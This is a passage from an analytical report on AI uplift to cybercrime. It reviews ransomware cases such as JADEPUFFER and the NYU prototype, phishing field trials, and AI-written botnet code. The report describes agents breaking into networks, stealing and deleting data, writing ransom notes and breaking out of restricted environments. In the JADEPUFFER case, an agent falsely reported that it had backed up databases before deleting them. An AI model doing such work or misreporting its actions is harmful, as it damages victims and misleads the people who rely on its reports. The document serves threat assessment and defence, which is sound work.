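Models have improved further since then. AISI reported in 2026 that a version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. In December, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. So although the RAND trial carefully measured what chatbots added in 2025, it is a poor guide to what a novice could do with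 a current agent that did not refuse.

### From exercises to crime

All of these studies tested intrusion or software analysis. None required participants to keep servers running for months, replace closed payment accounts, negotiate with victims or launder money, although routine upkeep is much of the work in criminal businesses. A person who finishes an attack chain has shown they can break into a practice network, but may still be unable to run a botnet or a ransomware operation.

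Participants also lacked the tools that criminals can buy. The two newcomers in the earlier ransomware example could pay a broker a few hundred dollars for a foothold in a company's network, so a model that helps them gain one themselves adds little. Taking over the network from there is harder. The gain that Yu and colleagues found in reaching internal networks is therefore more relevant to ransomware than the gain RAND found on the first steps, even though Yu and colleagues' participants were more skilled.

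Criminals have more than eight hours, which could raise or lower the uplift, because a few weeks would let a beginner learn to use a model well but would also let someone without one catch up. The effect of motivation is probably easier to predict. If part of RAND's onboarding effect came from keeping discouraged volunteers working, that effect may be smaller among people who expect a large ransom and would have persisted anyway.

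The practice networks were also easier targets in one respect, because nobody was defending them. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need defenders who can detect and respond to an attack, and that AI may help defenders too. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, people with the agent acted against forbidden targets 505 times, compared with 8 times in the control group. Four people accounted for most of these actions. A criminal would not be bound by the trial's limits, but that much stray activity could reveal an attack on a defended network.

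## Can a model run a ransomware attack?

In at least a few real extortion attacks, AI agents have done most of the technical work, including breaking into networks and stealing data. People set the goals in these attacks, and no published case shows a model negotiating a ransom or collecting one.

The strength of each account depends on what its author could see. A model's developer can read a criminal's instructions and the model's replies, but learns about the victim mainly from that exchange. A security company sees the commands that reach a victim's machines and has to infer who or what sent them. An analyst with only a copy of the malware may not know whether anyone has used it.

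### A laboratory demonstration

Researchers at New York University (NYU) could see both sides of the attack because they attacked their own machines. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes their program, which carries written instructions for a language model instead of ready-made code for locking files. The model writes that code during the attack.

The program sends the model one task at a time. When a task needs code, the program runs whatever the model writes and returns the output to the model, which checks whether the code worked. If it failed, the model writes a corrected version. The researchers call this a closed loop because no person takes part once the attack has begun.

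The attack has four phases. First, the model's code describes the machine and lists its files. Second, the model picks out the files that look sensitive and tries to read them. Third, it chooses whether to copy the files to the attacker, destroy them or encrypt them so that nobody can read them without a key, and it writes the code to do so. Finally, it writes a ransom note that refers to what it found.

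The researchers tested the program on a personal computer, a company server and a small computer that stood in for an industrial controller. For each type of machine, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files and placed ten sensitive files in each set. They used two open-weight models from OpenAI as the attacker, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. The table gives the share of runs in which each step succeeded, with a range where the result differed between machines.

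| Step | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the machine | 100% | 90–100% |
| Listing its files | 100% | 100% |
| Picking out sensitive files | 90–100% | 70% |
| Reading those files | 10–40% | 90–100% |
| Choosing what to do with them | 100% | 100% |
| Copying files out (personal computer) | 70% | 50% |
| Encrypting files (company server) | 90% | 80% |
| Destroying files (controller) | 100% | 90% |
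| Writing the ransom note | 100% | 100% |

The larger model did badly at reading files because it often refused to open private data. These refusals did little to hinder the attack. In the run that the researchers describe in most detail, the model refused to read the files but had already identified nine of the ten sensitive ones from the list. It went on to encrypt all nine, and the only effect of its refusal was to make the ransom note less personal.

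The success rates for picking out files are too high. The paper defines success at this step as finding all ten sensitive files, though an extortionist may not need them all. The larger model found only 69 per cent of them on average, and only 48 per cent on the controller, where the paper counts every run as a success.

The larger model always wrote correct encryption code, while the smaller one followed the specified method in only one of the eight runs that appeared to succeed. The researchers think the attacker could usually allow for such errors when unlocking the files, but in rare cases nobody could recover them, and the victim would have no reason to pay.

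People planned much of the attack that the paper describes as orchestrated by a model. They fixed the order of the phases, wrote the instructions for each task, limited the model to three kinds of damage and outlined the encryption procedure. The model mostly filled in the steps and repaired its own mistakes.

The test also began with the malicious program already running on the victim's machine, and it left out the break-in, the spread to other machines, the negotiation and the payment. Raz and colleagues estimate that a complete run would cost about $0.70 at commercial prices, and argue that such low costs would make smaller victims worth attacking. But criminals can already rent software that locks files reliably, so the prototype automated one of the stages where they could save the least.

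### How the prototype became "PromptLock"

On 26 August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. It had found samples on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for analysis. The samples came from the NYU project. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*, a university spokesperson said that a sample of the prototype had reached VirusTotal and that ESET had picked it up by mistake.

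ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, but said that nobody had seen it in a real attack and that it might be a proof of concept or unfinished work. On 3 September the company added that the researchers had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. ESET still calls the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That description of the code is defensible, but PromptLock is not evidence that criminals were using such software in 2025.

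### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in the same month, describes a criminal who had already used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The attacker demanded payment, as a ransomware gang would, but did not lock any files.

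The agent worked on every stage up to and including the ransom demand. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped break in, collected passwords and moved through the victims' networks. It wrote malware, copied data out and sorted it into personal, medical and financial records. It studied the victims' finances to suggest how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes that demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 within two or three days. For each victim, it listed other ways to profit from the data, such as selling it or threatening individuals named in it.

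The attacker gave the agent a file of preferred methods and told it what to achieve. According to Anthropic, the agent still made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to enter a network and which data to take. The agent had a much larger role than the model in the NYU prototype, where people had set the sequence of steps in advance.

Anthropic could see the work that passed through its own service, so it is a good source on what the agent did, but a less complete one on the results. The company says that the campaign "potentially" affected the 17 organisations, and it does not report whether any of them paid. It also concludes that one person with an agent can have the impact of a whole criminal team. The number of victims makes this plausible, but Anthropic had no comparison with what the same person could have done without the agent.

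A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described more attacks of this kind, some of them faster. It covers several groups that the company suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it unless paid. In one case the attackers broke into a software provider and used its systems to take data belonging to about 200 customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let a user stay signed in without a password, for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work.

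In another case, the attackers started with one stolen token and gained full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third breach, the attackers stole data in bulk within hours of first gaining access.

The attackers typically set a broad goal, such as retrieving data from a group of targets, and left the agent to examine the systems, write and run the code, and keep trying until it succeeded. Anthropic says that the attackers very often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. If so, the agents let them do work that they could not have done by hand, even slowly. People still did much of the other work. Most of the intrusions began with stolen credentials, and the attackers also used phishing messages and phone calls to trick employees into giving them access.

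The published account gives less detail about the money the attackers made. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press the company to pay, but Anthropic does not say whether the company paid. One attacker claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies' bug-bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws. The attacker was also extorting both companies.

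Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it warns that they are not typical. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, sometimes with access stolen from its customers. Anthropic found no such attacks that used its stronger Fable and Mythos models. The cases therefore show what criminals can do with agents, but not how often they use them or what the strongest models would add.

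### Models as toolmakers

A model can also contribute to ransomware without taking part in an attack. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a seller in Britain who used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package. Anthropic judged from the seller's activity on its service that the seller could not have written the encryption or fixed the software's faults without help. The seller advertised the ransomware and dealt with customers.

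This is fairly strong evidence that a model helped one person produce and market software that was apparently beyond their own ability. It is weaker evidence of added harm, because Anthropic does not identify anyone attacked with the software, and buyers could already get ransomware code elsewhere, some of it free.

An established group has also used a tool that a model probably wrote. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* reports that the company's X-Force researchers found new malware, which they named Slopoly, during a ransomware attack in early 2026. They attribute the attack to a group they call Hive0163. Slopoly let the group keep access to a server for more than a week, according to a passage from the report quoted in Security Affairs' *AI-assisted Slopoly malware powers Hive0163's ransomware campaigns*.

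IBM judged that Slopoly was probably AI-generated because its code had extensive comments, clearly named variables and an unused section that looked like a leftover from repeated drafts. IBM did not claim to know which model had produced it, according to VPN Central's *IBM links likely AI-generated Slopoly malware to Interlock ransomware attack*. The same website's *IBM links Hive0163 to AI-assisted Slopoly malware used for persistent access* reports that IBM considered the tool "mediocre at best" and worried more about how quickly attackers could now make such tools.

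Tidy, commented code is only modest evidence that a model wrote Slopoly, because careful programmers also write comments. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's November 2026 report for the security company Bitdefender, distinguishes attacks in which a model writes the malware, or helps engineers write it, from attacks that a model operates by choosing the commands, reading the results and adjusting. Slopoly is evidence only of a model writing malware, because even if a model did write it, a person could have used it like any other malware.

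### JADEPUFFER

The cloud security company Sysdig made the best-known claim that a model operated a ransomware attack. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls the attack the first documented ransomware operation driven from start to finish by a language model. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator, though many people use it for the agent.

The agent entered a machine through a known flaw in Langflow, a free program for building applications on language models. It searched the machine for passwords and keys, looked for other systems it could reach and arranged to keep its access. Next, it attacked a second server, which held a company's database and a service that stored settings for other software. The agent encrypted 1,342 of these settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted entire databases. It used no new techniques, and some of the weaknesses it exploited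 were years old.

Clark gives several reasons to think a model was in control. The attacker sent more than 600 distinct pieces of code in a short time, and many contained explanations of what they were for, including why certain databases were worth deleting. People rarely annotate code they will use only once, but models routinely do. The attacker also found ordinary text on the target and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood it.

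The most precise evidence is the speed of the repairs. The agent created an administrator account for itself and failed to log in. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible explanations at once, and 31 seconds after the failure it deleted the account and created a new one by a different method. The next login worked. A simple script can retry just as fast, but it would normally repeat the same action or follow a prepared list. The agent's correction fitted the particular fault, as did its corrections of other faults during the attack. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to read the error, find its cause and write the new code. This is a good argument, and stronger than the argument from comments, because it concerns how the attack ran and not only who wrote its parts.

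The attack failed as extortion. The agent generated an encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it to the operator, so according to Clark the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. The agent also wrote that it had backed up the databases before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

The payment address in the ransom note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, so the operator may have controlled it. Clark cannot tell which explanation is right.

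### How much did the agent do alone?

The phrase "from start to finish" needs qualification. HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* reports that Clark later said a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen a victim. The agent also used an administrator's password for the second server, but Sysdig never saw it find one. The original report describes the source as unknown, while Silicon Canals, relaying a TechCrunch article, reports that a person supplied the password. If so, the agent did not solve one of the harder parts of the attack, which was getting from the first machine into the more important second server.

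Sysdig could not see the operator, the model or the model's instructions, so it cannot rule out that a person intervened between steps, although the 31-second repair left little time for anyone to intervene during it. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) points out that the whole account comes from one vendor's research team and that no public authority has confirmed it. Sysdig sells protection against attacks of this kind, so it benefits from the attention, but it also published detailed evidence that others could examine.

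Several details suggest that the first machine was a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Clark never calls it one, but his report mentions a file saved "inside the jail" and uses the word "planted" for the text that the agent understood. After Sysdig published its findings, the attacker returned to the same machine and entered through the same flaw, which a real owner would probably have fixed by then.

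If the first machine was a decoy, that would explain why Sysdig has such a full record of the commands, which are still good evidence of how the agent behaved. But breaking into a machine that someone left open on purpose reveals little about whether the agent could break into a defended company. The report describes the second server as a real production system, and Sysdig learned what happened there from material captured on the first machine. The number 1,342 also appears in the agent's own revised ransom note.

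People draw different conclusions about what the case means for unskilled criminals. Clark concludes that anyone who can pay to run an agent can now run ransomware. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, says in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) that the operator looks like an amateur who let a model encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the key. The two views fit together reasonably well. An unskilled person can apparently use an agent to do serious damage, but neither this operator nor the agent took the care needed to make money from it.

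The operator seems to have learned from the failure within weeks. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) links a second attack to the same operator through the contact address in the ransom note. This time the agent brought a finished ransomware program, which targeted about 180 file types, including trained AI models. The program protected each encryption key with a second key that only the operator held, so the operator could sell the victim a way to recover the files.

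The agent's job was to get the program running. After its first attempt to fetch the file failed, it wrote and revised scripts to get out of the restricted part of the machine, and had a working version in less than five and a half minutes. A model may also have helped write the ransomware, but it no longer had to improvise the encryption during an attack. This division of labour is more sensible than the NYU prototype's, because locking files, unlike finding a way through an unfamiliar system, needs to work the same way every time. The extortion was still basic. Clark found an email address but no leak site, payment page or sign of stolen data.

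### Inferring a model from its timing

Bitdefender investigated a more conventional ransomware attack. An affiliate using the 3AM ransomware broke into a group of schools in the United Kingdom and used ordinary Windows tools to reach other schools. Baciu thinks a person and a model shared the work.

Baciu's main evidence is the timing of the commands. On 13 September the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker tried a slightly altered version 49 seconds after that, then abandoned the approach and ran a completely rewritten command after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Across nine retries, the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the attacker changed the command. New tasks came more slowly, and the simpler commands before this sequence were two to sixteen minutes apart.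 Baciu suggests that a person was choosing each task and a model was handling the retries.

Other clues also suggest that a model wrote the scripts. The attacker tried to contact the schools' backup software with settings that did not match its manual, a mistake typical of writing from memory. There were also numbered revisions of the same script, and output that included its own labels. These signs would look the same if the attacker had asked a chatbot for each script and run it by hand.

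Baciu acknowledges that Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's own machine, so it could not identify the model or tell whether a person was copying text to and from it. The retries were noticeably slower than those in the JADEPUFFER login repair, where the agent acted every 11 to 19 seconds. A slower model or slower commands could explain the longer delays, but the delays would also have given a person time to paste an error into a chat window and paste the answer back.

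The timing is strong evidence of an agent only if people rarely produce the same pattern without one. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 ransomware attacks use an agent, and that 8 of those 10 show steady, rapid retries. If a tenth of the other 90 attacks also show them, because some attackers are quick or have prepared alternatives, the pattern will appear in 8 attacks with an agent and 9 without one. An attack that shows the pattern would then be slightly more likely to be the work of a person without an agent. If only one in a hundred of the other attacks showed it, the chance that an agent was involved would be about 90 per cent. Nine retries in one attack are not enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth, though the other clues make it fairly likely that the attacker used a model in some way.

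### Which stages have good evidence?

The evidence that agents can do the work is strongest for the middle of an attack, where the attacker collects credentials, moves from one system to another, and finds and copies valuable data. Anthropic saw agents do this from the developer's side, and Sysdig recorded similar behaviour from the victim's side. Because the two companies observed different attacks from different sides, their accounts support each other better than two reports from the same side would. They also fit the results of the trials on practice networks. The main uncertainty is how well agents cope when defenders notice them and respond.

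The evidence is more mixed for the initial break-in. Agents can search for weak systems in bulk and exploit known flaws, but most of the ShinyHunters-linked attacks began with stolen credentials, and the decisive step of JADEPUFFER may also have relied on them.

Models can also encrypt files, as the laboratory tests showed. It is less clear whether they can do so during a real attack in a way that lets a paying victim recover the files. This probably matters little, since the second JADEPUFFER attack used a finished program for encryption and other attackers can rent one.

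Models have chosen the size of a ransom demand and written the threats, but none of the accounts describes a model negotiating with a victim, or receiving and laundering a payment. A negotiation may last for days, and the attacker has to prove that recovery is possible, answer counter-offers and decide when to accept less. ZeroFox, another security company, expects that extortion demands agents produce on their own will be broken in practice, as JADEPUFFER's first one was.

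This silence is only weak evidence that models cannot negotiate. Models can easily write polite and threatening emails in several languages, and a victim cannot easily tell who wrote them. A security company that records commands on a server would not see the negotiation, and a developer would see it only if the criminal used that developer's model. Laundering, however, depends on accounts, accomplices and services willing to handle the money, which a model cannot supply by writing well.

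## Can a model run mass phishing?

Language models can write phishing messages that people fall for, and can tailor thousands of them to their recipients for a few cents each. In at least one espionage campaign, agents also did most of the setup and running of the phishing. Skilled people still write messages at least as good, so models probably help mainly by making tailoring cheap. How much more money criminals make as a result is less clear, because they still have to get past mail filters and account protections and turn stolen details into cash.

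A model could make a message more persuasive, lower the cost of tailoring it to each target, or manage the campaign, which includes finding addresses, setting up websites and senders, sending the messages and watching for victims. Controlled trials have measured persuasiveness and cost. Researchers can't steal from participants, so they usually count how many click on a link. The evidence on campaign management comes from investigations of real attacks.

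### Models against human experts

In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) emailed 101 people they had recruited in and around universities by offering a $5 gift card or donation. They randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25.

| Message | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
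| Written by a model | 54% |
| Written by a model, with human corrections | 56% |

For the last two groups, an agent searched the web for each person and compiled a profile. 88 per cent of the profiles were accurate and useful. A second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote the email. Participants had stated their university and field when they signed up, which helped the agent find the right person.

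The model's messages clearly did better than the spam. The tie with the human experts is weaker evidence, because with groups this small the true click rates could differ by up to about 28 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one message for their whole group, while the model tailored each of its messages. The trial therefore doesn't show which would write the better message for the same person.

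A university review board approved the study. Participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, and the researchers told them about the phishing and the click tracking only afterwards, because a warning would have made them suspicious. The links led to a harmless survey.

The subject of a phishing message may matter more than whether a person or a model wrote it. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two kinds of message at a large educational organisation and found similar results overall. But 40 of 227 people clicked on a model-written message about a timely subject, and only 1 of 216 clicked on one about a common phishing subject.

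### Older volunteers

In 2025 Reuters (2025) and Heiding tested phishing on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Reporters used five chatbots to write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Each volunteer received between one and three of them. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked on a link, according to Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*

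The volunteers had consented to a study of behaviour around emails, and a Harvard ethics committee had approved it. Anyone who clicked went straight to a page that explained the test, and nobody gave up money or bank details.

This test had no comparison group, so it shows that model-written phishing can work on older people but not that it works better than other phishing. As a rough benchmark, Reuters cites figures from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients send simulated phishing emails to their own employees. About 5.8 per cent of those emails succeeded. The 11 per cent figure is not directly comparable because it is a rate per person, not per email. The volunteers clicked on 12 of the 268 emails they received, or 4.5 per cent, which is slightly below the benchmark, but the volunteers and the employees differ too much for a close comparison.

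Reuters notes that choosing the most convincing emails may have raised the click rate. Heiding and Lermen think that volunteers who knew they were in a study may have been more careful than usual, which would have lowered the rate.

### A trial with 7,741 employees

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these trials to compare tailored with generic phishing, which took place at a German technical university. The researchers started with only the email addresses of 7,741 employees and found public information about 4,010 of them. Small open-weight models wrote tailored messages to most of these 4,010. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 using the same information, spending seven minutes on each. The remaining employees received one of two generic messages.

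The table gives clicks as a share of delivered messages, calculated from the published counts. (The paper's own figure for the model's tailored messages, 10.0 per cent, is a share of messages sent.)

| Message | All recipients | Recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a person | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by a model | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a model | 3.7% | 6.8% |
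| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | 4.9% |

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, tailoring by a model raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 among employees with public information online, whom the researchers assigned to the different messages at random. The researchers conclude that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but most people who received a generic message had no public information online, and those people clicked less often. Even the smaller effect may partly reflect the topics of the messages, because the human-written generic email closely resembled one from the university's earlier phishing training and staff may have recognised it.

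The person did more than twice as well as the model. This is better evidence than the tie in Heiding's trial, because both writers tailored their messages and worked from the same information. But the models were small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in an informal comparison. A current leading model would probably close some of the gap.

More information about a target did not make the model's messages more effective. About 12 per cent of people with short or medium-length profiles clicked, but only 6.3 per cent of those with the longest profiles did. The researchers found that the model paraphrased long profiles more and kept less closely to their details. People with a large public presence may also be warier, although their click rates on the generic messages were only slightly lower.

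The ethical arrangements for Czybik and colleagues' experiment differed from those in the other trials. It was part of the university's compulsory security training, so employees did not consent individually and could not withdraw. The university's administration and its elected staff council approved the training, and data protection officers approved the research. The researchers warned employees in advance that an exercise was coming, checked every tailored email by hand and recorded clicks anonymously. The warning probably lowered all the click rates. Some researchers don't send such messages to their targets. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead asked people to rate how suspicious the messages looked, which is safer but doesn't show what they would do with a real email.

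### When a worse message earns more

The model in the German trial wrote weaker messages than the person did, but each of its messages cost about three cents. Collecting the information and writing one email by hand took about 34 minutes in a test that Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, an earlier version of their paper.

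The expected profit from a message is the chance that it produces a paying victim times the income per victim, minus the cost of the message. Suppose a criminal has 10,000 addresses, earns $200 from each victim and values an hour of work at $6. The figures below are invented, but the response rates for the generic and tailored messages are in roughly the same ratio as the click rates in the German trial.

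| Message | Cost per message | Response rate | Victims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | $0.01 | 0.10% | 10 | $1,900 |
| Generic, improved by a model | $0.01 | 0.12% | 12 | $2,300 |
| Tailored by a person | $3.00 | 0.50% | 50 | –$20,000 |
| Tailored by a better human writer | $3.00 | 0.60% | 60 | –$18,000 |
| Tailored by a model | $0.05 | 0.20% | 20 | $3,500 |

Tailoring messages by hand gets the most victims but loses the attacker the most money, and a better writer barely reduces the loss. Using the model gets fewer than half as many victims as either human writer who tailors messages, but it makes the largest profit. Cheap tailoring therefore matters most when the list of targets is long and each victim is worth little.

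Tailoring messages by hand, however, earns more than using the model once a victim is worth about $980, because it costs $2.95 more per message but raises the response rate by 0.3 percentage points. A criminal who hopes to trick one of 50 finance directors into a large transfer should care much more about the quality of the message than its cost.

Heiding and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. They assume that a successful attack earns $136 and that, in their middle case, 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to income, a rate they borrow from ordinary online marketing. At Russian wages, an attacker using the automated system would earn about $95 an hour more than a normal job pays, while human experts would earn $2 an hour less. The click rates were almost identical, so nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that each email takes one minute of human work with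 the automated system and 30 minutes without it. To recover the cost of building the system, the attacker would need to target about 10,000 people.

They acknowledge that they left out the time needed to turn a click into money. If each click took 15 minutes of further work, the gain of $95 an hour would fall to about $6.

### Managing the campaign

In the Reuters test, four chatbots also gave detailed advice on running a fraud from start to finish, but nobody tested the advice. Real attacks provide better evidence that agents can do the work themselves.

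The clearest documented case was espionage rather than ordinary crime. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes GTG-20006, a group it links to Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly governments, armed forces, diplomats and drone makers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

AI ran most stages of the group's phishing. It collected public information to build lists of targets, chose and registered web domains, set up the hosting, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. Once the group had access to an account, AI also helped keep that access and sort the stolen data. People intervened mainly to revise the agents' instructions. Anthropic says that in the operations it describes, people also chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

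One part of the campaign, which tricked people into granting access to their cloud email, obtained mail from at least eight organisations. Anthropic saw the agents' work directly, so the campaign is good evidence that they can handle the routine upkeep. It is weaker evidence about mass phishing, because Anthropic does not report how many messages the group sent or what share succeeded, and a spy service can spend far more on each target than a criminal who hopes to make $200. A spy service also doesn't need to turn its victims' data into money.

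Google can see how attackers use its Gemini models, and the uses it found in late 2025 were more modest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-backed groups that used Gemini mainly for research and writing. An Iranian group used it to look up official email addresses, invent a persona suited to a target's biography, and translate messages. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used it to research defence companies and their technical jobs and salaries. Another group, which Google has not linked to a country, searched for particular email accounts and soon afterwards targeted all of them with phishing.

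Google also describes attackers using models to hold long conversations that win a target's trust before they send any harmful file or link. In February, it had not seen state-backed groups gain any breakthrough capability, or found evidence that criminals were using the autonomous agents then on sale. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a move towards industrial-scale use of models. The GTG-20006 case fits that change, although the two companies observed different services and groups.

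### Filters, accounts and cash

A sceptic could reply that criminals already had persuasive templates and cheap kits, so writing never limited phishing. Criminals' real difficulties are getting messages delivered, getting into protected accounts and cashing out.

The evidence on filters is mixed. When Czybik and colleagues tested their university's commercial mail filter, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages, which suggests that the wording contained little the filter could detect. For the trial, they had set the filter to trust their server, so the click rates don't account for any messages it would normally have blocked. Filters can also check the sender and look for patterns across a campaign, and the researchers say that their repeated sender names would have exposed the campaign.

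Models can also help defenders. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15 per cent, which would make the model unusable as a filter for an ordinary inbox.

Filters matter even more to an attacker who pays for tailoring. In the invented example, a filter that stopped 90 per cent of all messages would cut the profit from the original generic campaign to $100 and make the model's tailored campaign lose $100. If the filter stopped 90 per cent of the generic messages but only half of the tailored ones, the tailored campaign would still make a $1,500 profit.

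In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, only 25 of the 71 people who clicked on a human-written message went on to enter any data. Account protections reduce the number of victims further, because a second login check can stop someone who has only a stolen password. GTG-20006 still got into cloud email accounts by abusing genuine sign-in processes, but ordinary criminals may find these protections harder to overcome.

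Cashing out is probably the strongest part of the objection. One of the volunteers in the Reuters test, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. If the criminal in the example could turn only ten victims' details into money, the model's tailored campaign would make $1,500, less than the $1,900 from the original generic messages. Three former forced labourers told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT in scam compounds to translate and answer victims' questions, so models can do some of the later work, but moving the money still takes accounts and accomplices, as it does in ransomware.

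The objection is weaker for attackers who want access to an organisation, because one employee's account may be enough for a ransomware attack worth far more than $200. Those attackers can often buy access instead, so cheap tailoring of phishing messages would help them most when they want to get into a particular organisation and no broker is selling access to it.

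## Can a model build and run a botnet?

Models have helped criminals write botnet software and control small groups of hijacked machines. In laboratory tests, agents have also broken into computers and installed working copies of a model on them. But there is much less evidence for whole botnets than for ransomware. In the two best-documented criminal cases, one botnet was tiny and the other's software was partly broken. Models also have less to add here, because anyone has been able to download working botnet code since 2016.

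A botnet's operator has to infect new devices, control them, keep the botnet running when devices and servers are lost, and make money from it. A model could help with any of these tasks.

### What novices could do with Mirai

The code released in 2016 belonged to Mirai, a botnet of cameras, video recorders and home routers. It spread by trying common factory-set passwords, and its operators used it to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, traced its first seven months. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and grew to about 600,000 at its peak.

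After the release, competing operators launched dozens of variants. The researchers sorted the control servers into 33 groups and estimated the size of each group's botnet from how often devices looked up its servers. The largest group attacked Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, disrupting Amazon, Netflix and Twitter, even though the group's software showed no sign of further development. Another group quickly added new passwords to its software but ranked only 19th in size, so better code was evidently not enough to build a large botnet.

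By 2018, inexperienced people were making small changes to Mirai's code and renting out the resulting botnets, according to Avast's *Seven new Mirai variants and the aspiring cybercriminal behind them*. One of them published the code of seven variants and sold a service that set up botnets for others, so a novice with a little money didn't need to understand the software.

Keeping the devices was harder. A Mirai infection disappeared when the device restarted, and many of the hijacked video recorders were unstable. Ken Munro of the security company Pen Test Partners explained in The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017) that operators then had to race each other to infect the same devices again, so none could build a large botnet. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Griffioen used 7,500 decoy devices to study 300 million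 attempted infections, and similarly concluded that Mirai and its variants would have died out if their operators had not kept restarting the spread by infecting new devices.

An invented example shows why. Suppose each infected device infects 0.8 others, on average, before it restarts. If the operator infects 100 devices directly, they infect 80 more, which infect 64, and so on:

100 + 80 + 64 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500

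The spread then stops until the operator starts it again. Raising the average from 0.8 to 0.9 would double the total to 1,000, and above 1 the botnet would keep growing by itself until it ran short of suitable devices. A model could therefore make a large difference by finding slightly better ways to spread or to stay on a device. But people have been making such improvements for years. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) describes variants that keep the original code and add newer ways into devices.

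### Spreading with a model's code

In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described TuxBot, a botnet program for household devices that a model had partly written. Unit 42 had the full source code, in which the developer had left the model's working notes, including remarks about what "the user" wanted. About 60 files also began with a warning that the code was only for education and authorised research. These notes and warnings are much stronger evidence of a model's involvement than the tidy comments in the Slopoly malware.

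Unit 42 estimates that about 70 per cent of TuxBot worked. It could spread by guessing passwords, take orders over an encrypted channel and flood targets with traffic, but its three main systems for exploiting software flaws all failed, each for a different reason. It also offered 78 kinds of attack that relied on only six working parts or placeholders, so a customer who chose one kind could get another.

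Unit 42 blames most of the faults on the model's code, which looked convincing and which the developer evidently never checked. That is doubtful for at least one fault, which Unit 42's own account traces to an encryption key that the developer changed in one place but not in another. The developer had taken much of the code from older botnets and the passwords from an existing list. The model seems to have helped the developer assemble a bigger program than they could check, without giving the program a better way to spread.

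Those faults may not last. Unit 42 repaired several of them with a few requests to a model and detected six new samples in April 2026, so a more complete version probably exists. The code alone can't show how many devices TuxBot infected.

### Copying the model itself

Mirai was small enough to run on a camera. An agent that spreads by copying itself has to transfer a whole language model, which is far larger and needs a powerful server. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this.

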